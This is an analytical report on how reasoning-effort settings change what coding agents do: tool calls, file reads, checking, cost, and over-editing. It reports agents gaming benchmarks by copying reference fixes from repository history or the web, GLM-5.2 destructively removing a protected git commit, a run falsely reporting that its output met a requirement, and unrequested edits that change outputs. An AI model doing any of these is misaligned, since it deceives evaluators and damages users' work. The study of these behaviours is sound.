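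Most of these statements concern particular models, and Anthropic tells developers to recheck model-specific techniques before applying them to other models. For example, it lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, so the older model's restraint at low effort may not carry over to the newer one. A fair test of a company's statement would run the model it names at different effort levels, with the same system prompt each time and a token limit high enough not to cut runs short. It would also need repeated attempts at each task, since the companies mostly write "tends to" and "might".

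| Claim | Source and model | What to measure at each level | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort means fewer tool calls | Anthropic, Claude models generally | Attempted tool calls per run | Calls stay level or rise as effort falls |
| Lower effort combines operations | Anthropic, Claude models generally | Operations per tool call | No increase at lower effort |
| Higher effort means reading more files | Hallie, Claude in Claude Code | Distinct files whose contents the agent saw | More read actions on the same files |
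| Higher effort means more verification | Hallie, Claude in Claude Code | Test runs and other checks after an edit | Checks stay level while other work grows |
| Higher effort means going further between check-ins | Hallie, Claude in Claude Code | Tool calls between questions to the user | The interval stays level or shrinks |
| Higher effort means more check-ins | Anthropic, Fable 5 in Cowork | Questions and progress notes per run, counted separately | Neither count rises |
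| Low and medium effort keep work to the request | Anthropic, Opus 4.7; Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Unrequested changes, counted apart from extra reads and tests | As many unrequested changes at low as at xhigh |
| Higher effort brings unrequested tidying | Anthropic, Fable 5 | Unrequested changes, with and without the suggested instruction | No increase without the instruction |
| Lower effort means more literal readings | Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Related items changed when the request names only one | The same number at every level |
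| Higher effort means fuller code comments | Anthropic, Claude models generally | Comment lines added, counted apart from code | Comments grow no faster than code |

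## Tool calls and file reads at different effort levels

Anthropic's claim that lower effort means fewer tool calls holds for at least one of its models, Claude Opus 4.8. Badertdinov and Golubev found this by running the model in Claude Code on 110 Python tasks from spring 2026. They ran each task twice at low, medium, high and xhigh effort, for 880 trajectories in all. This is the most direct measurement so far of how an effort setting changes what a coding agent does.

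The table gives averages per run at three of the four effort levels. An action is one attempted tool call. The 95% confidence interval is the range of plausible values for the true difference between low and xhigh. If it includes zero, the data don't clearly show a change.

| Per run | Low | Medium | xhigh | Difference, low to xhigh (95% interval) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) | 74% |
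| Exploration and read actions | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 | +12.7 (11.0 to 14.5) | 88% |
| File-changing events | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 | +3.0 (2.3 to 3.6) | 55% |
| Formal test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) | 15% |
| Switches between types of action | 19.0 | 23.0 | 34.5 | +15.6 (13.7 to 17.5) | 82% |

At high effort, the agent averaged 39.8 actions. Moving from low to medium and from medium to high added about four actions each, while moving from high to xhigh added 14.6, or 63% of the total increase from low to xhigh. A developer choosing between low and high should expect a difference of about 27%, since the 74% difference is between low and xhigh.

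### Where the additional actions go

Exploration and reading rose from 46% of all attempted actions at low effort to 50% at xhigh, and account for 55% of the additional actions. The number of file-changing events also rose, but more slowly than the total, so their share fell.

Reading, editing and formal tests account for about 16 of the 23 additional actions. The rest are software builds, other commands and calls that the researchers' program could not classify.

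The agent also switched between types of action more often at xhigh, but the rate was about six switches for every ten actions at both ends of the effort range. That rate would have fallen if the agent had done all its additional reading in one block at the start, so the reading was probably spread through the run.

These results give little support to Hallie's claim that Claude runs more tests at higher effort. The interval for the change in formal tests ranges from a decrease to an increase of almost half. However, formal tests here include only calls to recognised testing tools, not short scripts that the agent writes to try out its fix. The agent may therefore have done more informal checking, as other studies of longer runs have found.

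Badertdinov and Golubev also looked for wasted effort at the end of each run by counting the actions after the agent's last successful change to a non-test file or its last passing test, whichever came later. The average was 6.1 at low effort and 5.6 at xhigh, with no clear difference. This rules out a large increase in aimless activity after the work is finished, but the count wouldn't detect an agent that rereads the same file halfway through.

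The clearest change was in how often the agent reviewed its work after its last edit to a non-test file, using commands such as "git diff", which shows changed lines, or "git status", which lists changed files. It did so in 12.7% of runs at low effort, 24.1% at medium and 66.8% at xhigh, a rise of 54.1 percentage points from low to xhigh (95% interval 45.9 to 61.8).

Commands that inspect changes made up 0.7% of actions at low effort and 2.2% at xhigh. That is roughly one more per run, so the difference would barely show in a count of tool calls. These commands could help the agent notice an unrequested change, but the measure doesn't track whether it then removed any.

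### What the counts can and cannot show

A rule-based parser sorts the actions into ten categories, including one for calls it cannot identify. "Exploration and read actions" combines three of these categories: looking through folders, searching the code and reading files.

The parser agreed with a panel of language models on the main type of action 82.4% of the time, but the sample deliberately included many rare types, so its accuracy on an ordinary run could be higher or lower. Badertdinov and Golubev also measured agreement on finer details, which was 96.6% on whether a read opened a file directly or continued through one, 77.0% on whether the target was a test file, and 68.8% on whether a change created, edited or deleted something. They had no human labels to check the panel against.

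Parser errors that are equally common at every effort level would make the differences between levels less clear but would not reverse them. Errors would matter more if the agent used unusual commands more often at xhigh. The figure for looking over changes is the most prone to error because the parser must first identify the last change to a non-test file, but parser errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 12.7% to 66.8%.

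The three additional file-changing events per run at xhigh don't measure how large the edits were, because an event can be anything from a one-character correction to a whole new test file. They also don't show whether the edits stayed within the request, because the parser never compares a change with the request.

The number of read actions doesn't measure breadth either, because an agent can read the same file several times. Badertdinov and Golubev describe the additional activity as "wider exploration", but their figures show only that activity increased. The parser extracts file paths, so one could also count the distinct files at each level from the same trajectories, but they don't report that count.

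### Other models and other tasks

GPT-5.5 responded to effort at least as strongly as Opus 4.8. On the same 110 tasks, in a generic harness that gives the model a command line, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions per run at medium effort and 43.4 at xhigh, an increase of 79%. Opus 4.8's average in Claude Code rose by 53% between the same two levels. The share of GPT-5.5's actions that changed files fell from 15.8% to 11.2%. These shares imply roughly four file-changing actions per run at medium effort and five at xhigh.

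Agents can do more at higher effort even when the task doesn't need it. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the average number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. Their harness required exactly one command per reply, so model calls closely approximate tool calls here.

The increase isn't always steady, however. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build working software from a written specification and three examples. They ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two of these tasks: the core of a business accounting and inventory system, and the part of a drafting program that handles two-dimensional shapes.

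On the business system, turns (the model's successive replies in the agent loop) rose with each increase in effort, from 9 at low to 18, 20, 30 and then 31 at max. On the drafting program, turns went from 65 at low to 64 and fell to 46 at high, before rising to 101 and then 121 at max. Every run got full marks, so the extra work could not raise the score. Liu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and caution against reading the flat scores as evidence that effort doesn't matter.

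The dip in turns at high effort on the drafting program partly reflects longer turns. The high-effort run took 46 turns, lasted 32 minutes and cost $7.09, while the low-effort run took 65 turns, lasted 24 minutes and cost $6.95. The dip could also be chance, since there is only one figure for each task and effort level and no measure of variation between runs. Neither task is a good test of whether effort increases reading, because the agent was writing new software instead of navigating an existing codebase.

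The number of turns differed more between the two tasks than between most effort levels. The drafting program's lowest turn count at any effort level was higher than the business system's count at max. An average over a mixed set of tasks can therefore shift considerably if the mix changes, even when the effort level stays the same.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme difference between models. Its agents answered questions that required them to look up and analyse data, but they sometimes answered without making any tool calls. On KramaBench, a set of 104 such tasks, GPT-5.4 did this 24% of the time with reasoning off, 8% at medium effort and 3% at high. GPT-5.5 did it 96% of the time at low effort, 89% at its default and 78% at high. The pattern was much the same on a second benchmark with 380 tasks.

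Higher effort almost eliminated GPT-5.4's tendency to answer without looking at the data, but only reduced GPT-5.5's. At high effort on KramaBench, GPT-5.5 was right 49% of the time when it used tools and 20% when it didn't, although it may have skipped them on different kinds of question. GPT-5.5 was an active coding agent in Badertdinov and Golubev's tests, so this tendency doesn't carry over to every task and harness.

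### Effort compared with model and harness

The table below compares effort with other developer choices on the same 110 coding tasks. In each row, only the item in the first column changes.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Actions per run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, low to xhigh | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 31.3 to 54.4 | +74% |
| Effort, high to xhigh | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 39.8 to 54.4 | +37% |
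| Effort, medium to xhigh | GPT-5.5, generic harness | 24.2 to 43.4 | +79% |
| Model, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium effort, generic harness | 24.4 to 12.8 | −48% |
| Model, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | High effort, generic harness | 33.2 to 47.6 | +43% |
| Harness, generic to Claude Code | Opus 4.8, high effort | 33.2 to 39.8 | +20% |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort label nearly halved the number of actions, a slightly larger proportional drop than moving Opus 4.8 from xhigh to low. Newer models don't always act less, though. The Opus models averaged 47.2 actions in version 4.6, 42.8 in 4.7, 33.2 in 4.8 and 47.6 in Opus 5. Upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 at high effort could add about as much activity as raising Opus 4.8 from high to xhigh.

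An agent that takes fewer actions may not read less. Sol, for example, often prints hundreds of lines with one command. Agents with similar success rates can also behave differently. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or the share spent exploring. When the researchers compared two halves of the same agent's runs, the halves differed this way only 6.4% of the time, so chance explains little of the difference between models.

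The choice of model also makes a large difference on the software-building tasks. Across thirteen tasks, Liu and colleagues report an average of 20.8 turns for Claude Fable 5.1 and 74.1 for Opus 5, both in Claude Code. Proportionally, that gap is about as large as the one between low and max effort on the business system. Fable tended to write a complete module in one turn, while Opus built its modules through smaller edits.

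The harness had a smaller effect on the number of actions, but large enough to distort a comparison of effort levels. Opus 4.8 took fewer actions at high effort in the generic harness than at medium effort in Claude Code, so someone who didn't know the harness had changed might conclude that higher effort reduces activity.

The harness also changed how the agent worked, while effort level had little effect. In the generic harness, Opus 4.8 used a command that prints selected lines for 61.0% of its reads. In Claude Code, which has its own tool for reading files, it did so for 2.4% to 3.6% of reads across effort levels.

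How often an agent reviews its changes also depends on the harness. At high effort, commands for reviewing changes made up 3.9% of Opus 4.8's actions in the generic harness and 1.3% in Claude Code. Raising effort to xhigh in Claude Code increased the share only to 2.2%. The jump from 12.7% to 66.8% of runs therefore applies to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and could be smaller in a harness where the agent already reviews its changes often.

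### Does the agent open more files?

No published comparison of effort levels in a coding agent appears to count the distinct files the agent read. *Agent trajectories as programs* counts files, but to compare models rather than effort levels. It finds that, for most models, opening more files beyond a certain point is associated with struggling on a task rather than solving it. A higher file count at higher effort would therefore not be a good sign by itself.

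The closest equivalent comes from scientific analysis. In *EarthVerse*, Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions about natural disasters, each with typically about 34 files, such as weather records, satellite measurements and official reports. They prompted the agents to look at the list of files first and then choose only those they needed. In one experiment, they ran GPT-5.5 at five effort settings on the same set of tasks. The score in the table, out of 100, combines the quality of the answer and the quality of the research behind it.

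| Effort | Tool calls | Read calls | Files opened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.68 | 3.84 | 7.00 | 51.30 |
| Low | 13.70 | 5.64 | 9.44 | 58.51 |
| Medium | 16.20 | 6.84 | 10.71 | 63.13 |
| High | 13.96 | 5.15 | 9.92 | 73.80 |
| xhigh | 10.25 | 4.75 | 10.25 | 68.58 |

There are more files than read calls because one call can open several files. From none to medium effort, tool calls grew by 87% and files opened by 53%. From medium to xhigh, tool calls fell by 37%, but the agent opened almost as many files. Counting only tool calls would therefore overstate how much more widely the agent read at medium than at none, and would make its investigation at xhigh look much narrower than it was.

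The score rose by more than ten points between medium and high effort, although the agent opened slightly fewer files. Cui and colleagues conclude that higher effort changes how the agent treats evidence more than how much it collects. They say the agent does more comparing of interpretations and revisiting of calculations between reads. In a second version of the experiment, where the agent had to review its evidence before answering, the number of files opened rose from 7.42 with no reasoning to 12.13 at high effort, then fell to 10.14 at xhigh.

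The xhigh figures probably rest on very few tasks. Without the review, the averages for tool calls, read calls and files are all exact multiples of a quarter, as they would be for four tasks. With the review, the same averages all match multiples of a seventh, as they would for seven tasks. If some tasks in the fixed set are missing at xhigh, the remaining ones may be easier or harder than the full set. The increase from none to medium is therefore better supported than the levelling-off afterwards.

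A levelling-off would still make sense for these tasks. Tasks across the whole benchmark require about seven sources on average, so an agent that has opened ten well-chosen files may gain little from an eleventh. But a software repository can contain thousands of files, and changing one function can affect callers in many of them, so an agent at xhigh could have good reason to open far more than ten.

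## What agents do with the additional steps

An agent at high effort may take more steps because it needs them, for instance on a hard problem it would have abandoned at low effort. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a comparison of 19 coding agents, found that every agent's runs got longer as tasks got harder. An average over a whole benchmark therefore mixes useful persistence with unnecessary work. Sun and colleagues separate the two by comparing costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where low effort was already enough.

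They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four downloadable models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two of their four benchmarks involve agents: Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks and a sample of 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which require changes to real software repositories. The other two, AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), use a single model call per attempt.

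The researchers tested each model at a range of effort levels on each benchmark. They ran each agentic task only once per level, so the result on any one task may be due to chance. They did not test the GPT and Claude models at the max level because of the cost.

### Paying more for tasks that low effort solves

On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, its model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. Its average cost on those tasks rose faster, from $0.27 to $1.24, so each call cost about 2.4 times as much.

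Calls get more expensive partly because the model generates more text in each one and partly because the harness resends the whole history every time. If each call adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total text the model processes. Sol's input charges rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60.

The same pattern appears on DeepSWE, whose developers have published four runs per task at each effort level. Sun and colleagues found that, for each of the five models they analysed, the cost of tasks that were always solved rose with every step up in effort. Input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost.

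These results are hard to reconcile with Hallie's statement that higher effort "generally won't artificially inflate usage for simple tasks", but she was describing Claude, so the Sol results can't disprove it. Claude Sonnet 5 is a fairer test. From low to xhigh effort, its cost on tasks it always solved tripled on Terminal-Bench and rose 5.2-fold on DeepSWE. But those runs used generic harnesses instead of Claude Code, and a task that Sonnet 5 always solves isn't necessarily simple.

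Liu and colleagues come closer, because they ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. On their business accounting and inventory system, the cost rose from $1.00 at low effort to $4.79 at max, and the model earned full marks at every level. Few developers would call that task simple either. The extra spending may also not be "artificial", since rerunning the tests on a correct fix confirms that it works. The evidence shows Claude models spending several times as much on tasks they could already solve, but whether they do so on a one-line date fix remains untested.

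Agents don't always use the extra tokens to take more steps. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks, Opus 5 generated 3.4 times as many tokens at max effort as at low effort but took only 11% more turns. Its success rate rose from 35.0% to 50.6%, so the additional tokens may well have been worthwhile.

A user normally sees only one run and can't tell whether the additional steps were necessary. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't judge even afterwards how much of the work was needed.

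### More calls with reasoning off

The lowest reasoning setting can cost more than a higher one. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 5.4 model calls at low effort to 21.5 with reasoning off, which made its runs 4.58 times as expensive.

Sun and colleagues don't name the benchmark for this result, but it is probably Terminal-Bench. The only other possibility is SWE-Bench Pro, because the remaining two benchmarks use single calls. Sun and colleagues cite the result as a case where "none" cost more than every other level, which would not be true of Luna on SWE-Bench Pro, where xhigh cost 5.34 times as much as low.

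Agents probably substitute trial and error for reasoning, as expected when tokens are penalized. Each attempt adds a command and its output to the history, and Luna's input charges rose twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task. This increase exceeded its savings on reasoning tokens.

Inkling breaks the expected order in another way. It solved 38 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off, but 28 at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, its success rate was also lower at low effort than with reasoning off.

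Even with reasoning on, low effort can use more tokens per solved task than higher effort. In one condition of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. This measure includes the tokens from failed runs, so frequent failures can make it high even if each run is short.

### More checking

To find out what agents do in the longer runs, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps by type of behaviour. They used 30 tasks from each agentic benchmark and compared each model's lowest reasoning level with its highest. The share of behaviour spent evaluating work changed the most.

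They then counted three kinds of checking: planning a check, running one, and confirming that a result matched what the agent expected. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at the higher level, both on tasks they solved at the two levels and on tasks they failed at the two levels. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average count rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

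By definition, the outcome did not change in either group, so these figures can't show how often an extra check turns a failure into a success. They do show that agents add checks even when the checks don't change the result. The labels also cover informal checks and statements of intent, which may be why they show a clear rise while Badertdinov and Golubev found no rise in formal test runs. Their agent did, however, review its finished changes far more often at xhigh.

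Agents seem to do a habitual amount of checking and adjust it little to the task. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation whether tasks were simple or complex, and weak agents spent 12% to 19%. If higher effort raises the habitual amount, easy tasks get extra checks too. Sun and colleagues similarly describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier than to an upper limit that agents reach only when they need to.

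Running more checks also doesn't guarantee that an agent runs the right one. In the Terminal-Bench task dna-insert, Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that requirement, while the low-effort run passed.

### Looking up the existing fix

Higher effort also changed where Sol looked for solutions. SWE-Bench Pro uses changes that developers had already made to public software, and its original test environment included each repository's later history, so an agent could find and copy the developers' fix (the reference fix). Sol read that fix on 7 of the 44 tasks at low effort (15.9%) and on 33 at xhigh (75.0%).

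On one task from the Open Library website's code, Sol with reasoning off worked from the issue description and the code, and finished in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work and then searched the repository's history, where it found the official fix. It overwrote its own file with the official version, ran the tests that came with the fix and confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte. The xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs passed.

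Reading a repository's history counts as wider exploration if exploration is measured by the number of sources consulted. It is often sensible, since the history can explain why the code looks as it does. But a developer with a new bug can't look up the fix, because it hasn't been written yet. A benchmark that contains the later fix therefore rewards searching that would not help in ordinary work.

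Sun and colleagues then removed the history and limited internet access to approved package registries, which supply software libraries. Sol still tried to find the answer online on 4 tasks at low effort (9.1%) and 30 at xhigh (68.2%), but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

The table shows how many of the 44 tasks each model solved at its lowest reasoning level and at the highest level tested, before and after this correction.

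| Model | Levels | Original environment | Corrected environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low, xhigh | 17 to 37 | 21 to 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low, xhigh | 25 to 32 | 22 to 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, xhigh | 27 to 34 | 26 to 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 24 to 35 | 25 to 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 29 to 31 | 24 to 19 |
| Inkling | low, max | 8 to 29 | 11 to 24 |
| Kimi K3 | low, max | 29 to 41 | 24 to 31 |
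| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low, max | 26 to 37 | 24 to 32 |

Every model gained less from higher effort in the corrected environment. Their combined gain fell from 91 tasks to 29, and Sol's gain disappeared. With one run per task, a change of a few tasks for a single model could be chance. The blocked connection may also have kept agents from reading useful documentation, so copied answers might not explain the whole drop.

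The doubling of Sol's calls was measured in the original environment, so lookups must account for part of it. But they don't explain the general rise in cost. In the corrected environment, the top level still cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest reasoning level on tasks that were always solved, depending on the model.

The coding-tool company Cursor found the same behaviour in a different model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an automated audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at max effort. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Cursor sells a competing model, but Jain reports that the SWE-bench Pro score of Cursor's own model fell further than any other in the study once Cursor blocked both sources.

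Jain's scores by effort level, from a related benchmark in several programming languages, are less dramatic than Sol's. Blocking access to the answers lowered Opus 4.8's score by 5.2 points at low effort, 4.0 at medium, 3.8 at high, 8.2 at xhigh and 9.1 at max. The loss was greatest at the top two levels but didn't rise steadily with effort. About two thirds of the improvement from low to max remained.

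Agents also tried to find the answers more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping. A later version of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), is designed to be harder to game.

### A run that removed a protected commit

The study's clearest case of an agent damaging something at high effort comes from the Terminal-Bench task sanitize-git-repo. At max effort, GLM-5.2 rewrote the repository's history and removed a protected commit. That run included more checking than the lower-effort run that passed, but none of it prevented the mistake.

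Rewriting the history can look thorough because the secrets in this task, such as passwords and access keys, stay in a repository's old versions after someone deletes them from the current files. Letta's *Repository Sanitization Skill*, a set of instructions for agents doing this kind of work, includes removing sensitive data from the history. GLM-5.2 may therefore have overreached or made a reasonable guess, depending on how clearly the task limited the clean-up.

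One case is enough to show that a maximum-effort run can be more destructive than a lower-effort one, and that extra checking doesn't reliably catch the damage. It doesn't establish that effort was the cause, because the agent ran only once at each level and might have done the same at the lower level on another attempt. It also doesn't show how often this happens. Counting added lines would not have revealed the damage, because the agent caused it by removing things.

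### Tasks lost at higher effort

At its highest effort level, each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task that it had solved at its lowest. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Losses like these would occur even if effort made no difference. If an agent had an even chance of solving 20 of the 89 tasks at either level and always got the same result on the other 69, it would lose five tasks and gain five on average with one run per level.

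Sun and colleagues also applied a stricter test, using the four DeepSWE runs per task. They counted a task as solved if at least one run passed, and as lost only if all four failed at the next effort level up. Every model still lost at least one task at every increase in effort. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85 of the 113 tasks.

Four runs don't remove the noise, though. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail it four times in a row about 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues say the losses occur at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. A user who runs the agent once at higher effort can still see it fail a task it would have solved at low effort.

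Some losses may have real causes. Anthropic warns users that a model working at too high an effort level may reach a correct answer, keep verifying and "talk itself out of it". Cost and time limits may also explain some losses. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct solution counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5, and Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits, so a slow run could fail regardless of the quality of its work.

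*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, compared ten models at low and high effort. High effort helped five models and made no clear difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, saw its score fall from 13.5% to 3.0% because loops of repetitive reasoning used up its steps. It reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds.

### Starting low and escalating

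If low effort solves many tasks and high effort solves some of the others, a developer could start with low effort and use high effort only after a failure. Sun and colleagues call this "naïve laddering". The agent makes one attempt at its lowest reasoning level and, if that attempt fails an outside check, makes a fresh attempt at the highest.

The laddering results were calculated from existing runs. Laddering gets credit for every task that either level solved, so it can't solve fewer tasks than always using the top level. The cost comparison is more informative. Laddering was cheaper for seven of the eight models on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, with a median saving of 15.5%. On Terminal-Bench it saved money for four models and cost more for the other four, including 88.3% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Laddering adds to the cost when the low-effort attempt usually fails.

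Some of the benefit comes simply from having a second attempt. The DeepSWE runs allow a comparison between laddering and two attempts at the same level. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task, including the second attempt when the first failed.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
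| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Every model solved the most tasks with two attempts at the top effort level. For Sol, this cost 59% more than laddering and raised the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. For Luna, it cost 38% more and raised the rate by 13.5 points, so a developer using Luna who cares mainly about success might reasonably skip the low-effort attempt.

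Choosing the right level in advance would save even more, but when Sun and colleagues asked the models to pick an effort level from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random ones. Hallie advises users to treat effort as a general preference rather than set it task by task, which makes sense if nobody can tell beforehand which tasks need more. OpenAI quotes a customer, the data company Hex, whose best results with GPT-5.6 came at low effort, where the model "didn't chase bad leads". The seller chose this testimonial, but it describes the kind of work where starting at low effort would help.

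Laddering depends on a reliable check, which many everyday tasks lack. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt starts from a clean copy. If the agent continues in the same folder, edits from the failed attempt may end up in the final change. A test that checks only whether the code works would accept Run C on its first attempt, even though the agent changed forty lines to correct one date.

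## Excess edits when the smallest correct fix is known

Tests can't be used to count the unneeded lines in a change like Run C, but Zhu and colleagues could count such lines because they used planted bugs. Their work was circulating as a blog post by April 2026 and appeared as a paper that September.

### Breaking working code

The code came from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. For each of 400 tasks, a program made one or two small changes to the solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting the end of a range by one. The researchers kept a changed version only if it failed the tests. Reversing the changes gives a known fix. Half of these fixes alter a single token, and none alters more than two lines, in functions that average about ten lines.

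The model sees the task description and the broken function, and replies with a repaired version. The researchers then calculate how much more it changed than the known fix did:

excess distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken code, G is the known fix and M is the model's repair. The value d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Tokens here are units of Python code, such as names, numbers and brackets.

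This made-up function should add up a list, but it skips the last item:

```
total = 0
for i in range(len(x) - 1):
    total += x[i]
return total
```

The function has 24 tokens, and the smallest fix deletes two of them, the minus sign and the 1. Suppose one model makes this fix and also adds seven tokens at the top, `if x is None: return 0`. Another model replaces everything with `return sum(x)`.

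| Repair | Tokens changed | Tokens in longer version | Distance from broken code | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fix | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix plus check for a missing list | 9 | 29 | 0.310 | 0.227 | +1 |
| `return sum(x)` | 21 | 24 | 0.875 | 0.792 | −1 |

The last repair is the shortest and perhaps the clearest, but it has by far the largest excess distance because it keeps so little of the original code. Excess distance measures how far a repair departs from the existing code, not its length.

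The last column shows a second measure, added cognitive complexity. A cognitive complexity score rises with each branch or loop, and rises more when they are nested. The researchers subtract the known fix's score from the model's. The extra check raises the model's score by adding a branch, while `sum` lowers it by removing the loop.

Excess distance agrees with developers' judgments of repairs, at least in short functions. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models wrote them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess distance 94.8% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a large excess distance, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

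### What the models added

GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to fix an off-by-one error. The extra lines checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The researchers gave the same broken function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

To find out what large edits contain, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five models, all with an excess distance of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad input checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the code. Another 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, and 24% added features such as plot labels. Many repairs did more than one of these.

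Excess edits that change a function's output are probably the most serious for users. In one case, GPT-5.5 fixed a function that records processor use, but also changed its output from one record per line to a single JSON array. The repair passed the tests, but the new format could break any other program that reads the file line by line.

Among the bug types most associated with over-editing, errors in list slices had both the highest pass rate (87.4%) and the largest average excess distance (0.353), so large edits weren't simply a sign that the model was struggling.

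### Reasoning on and off

Zhu and colleagues compare reasoning on with reasoning off, rather than several effort levels. "On" means the highest effort available or, for Claude, a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens. For GPT-5, the "off" column shows results at minimal effort.

The table lists the 19 models with results for both. The first three columns of figures show the average excess distance after a plain request to fix the function. The last column shows the change when the request also asks the model to preserve existing code. A positive change means larger edits with reasoning on. Changes are calculated before rounding.

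| Model | Off | On | Change | Change with preservation instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | +0.067 | −0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.397 | 0.438 | +0.041 | −0.042 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.106 | 0.145 | +0.039 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.129 | 0.145 | +0.016 | −0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.140 | 0.151 | +0.011 | −0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.252 | 0.258 | +0.006 | −0.031 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
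| GLM 5 | 0.097 | 0.099 | +0.002 | +0.011 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.188 | 0.187 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 | 0.149 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.235 | 0.232 | −0.003 | +0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | −0.008 | −0.007 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.109 | 0.100 | −0.008 | +0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | −0.010 | +0.008 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | −0.018 | −0.017 |
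| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.060 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.151 | 0.114 | −0.037 | −0.020 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.267 | 0.182 | −0.085 | −0.096 |

With the plain request, reasoning made the average edit smaller for 11 models and larger for 8. The average change across all 19 was almost zero, and for 14 it was less than 0.02 in either direction. The main experiment took one attempt per task, so many of the small differences could be due to chance.

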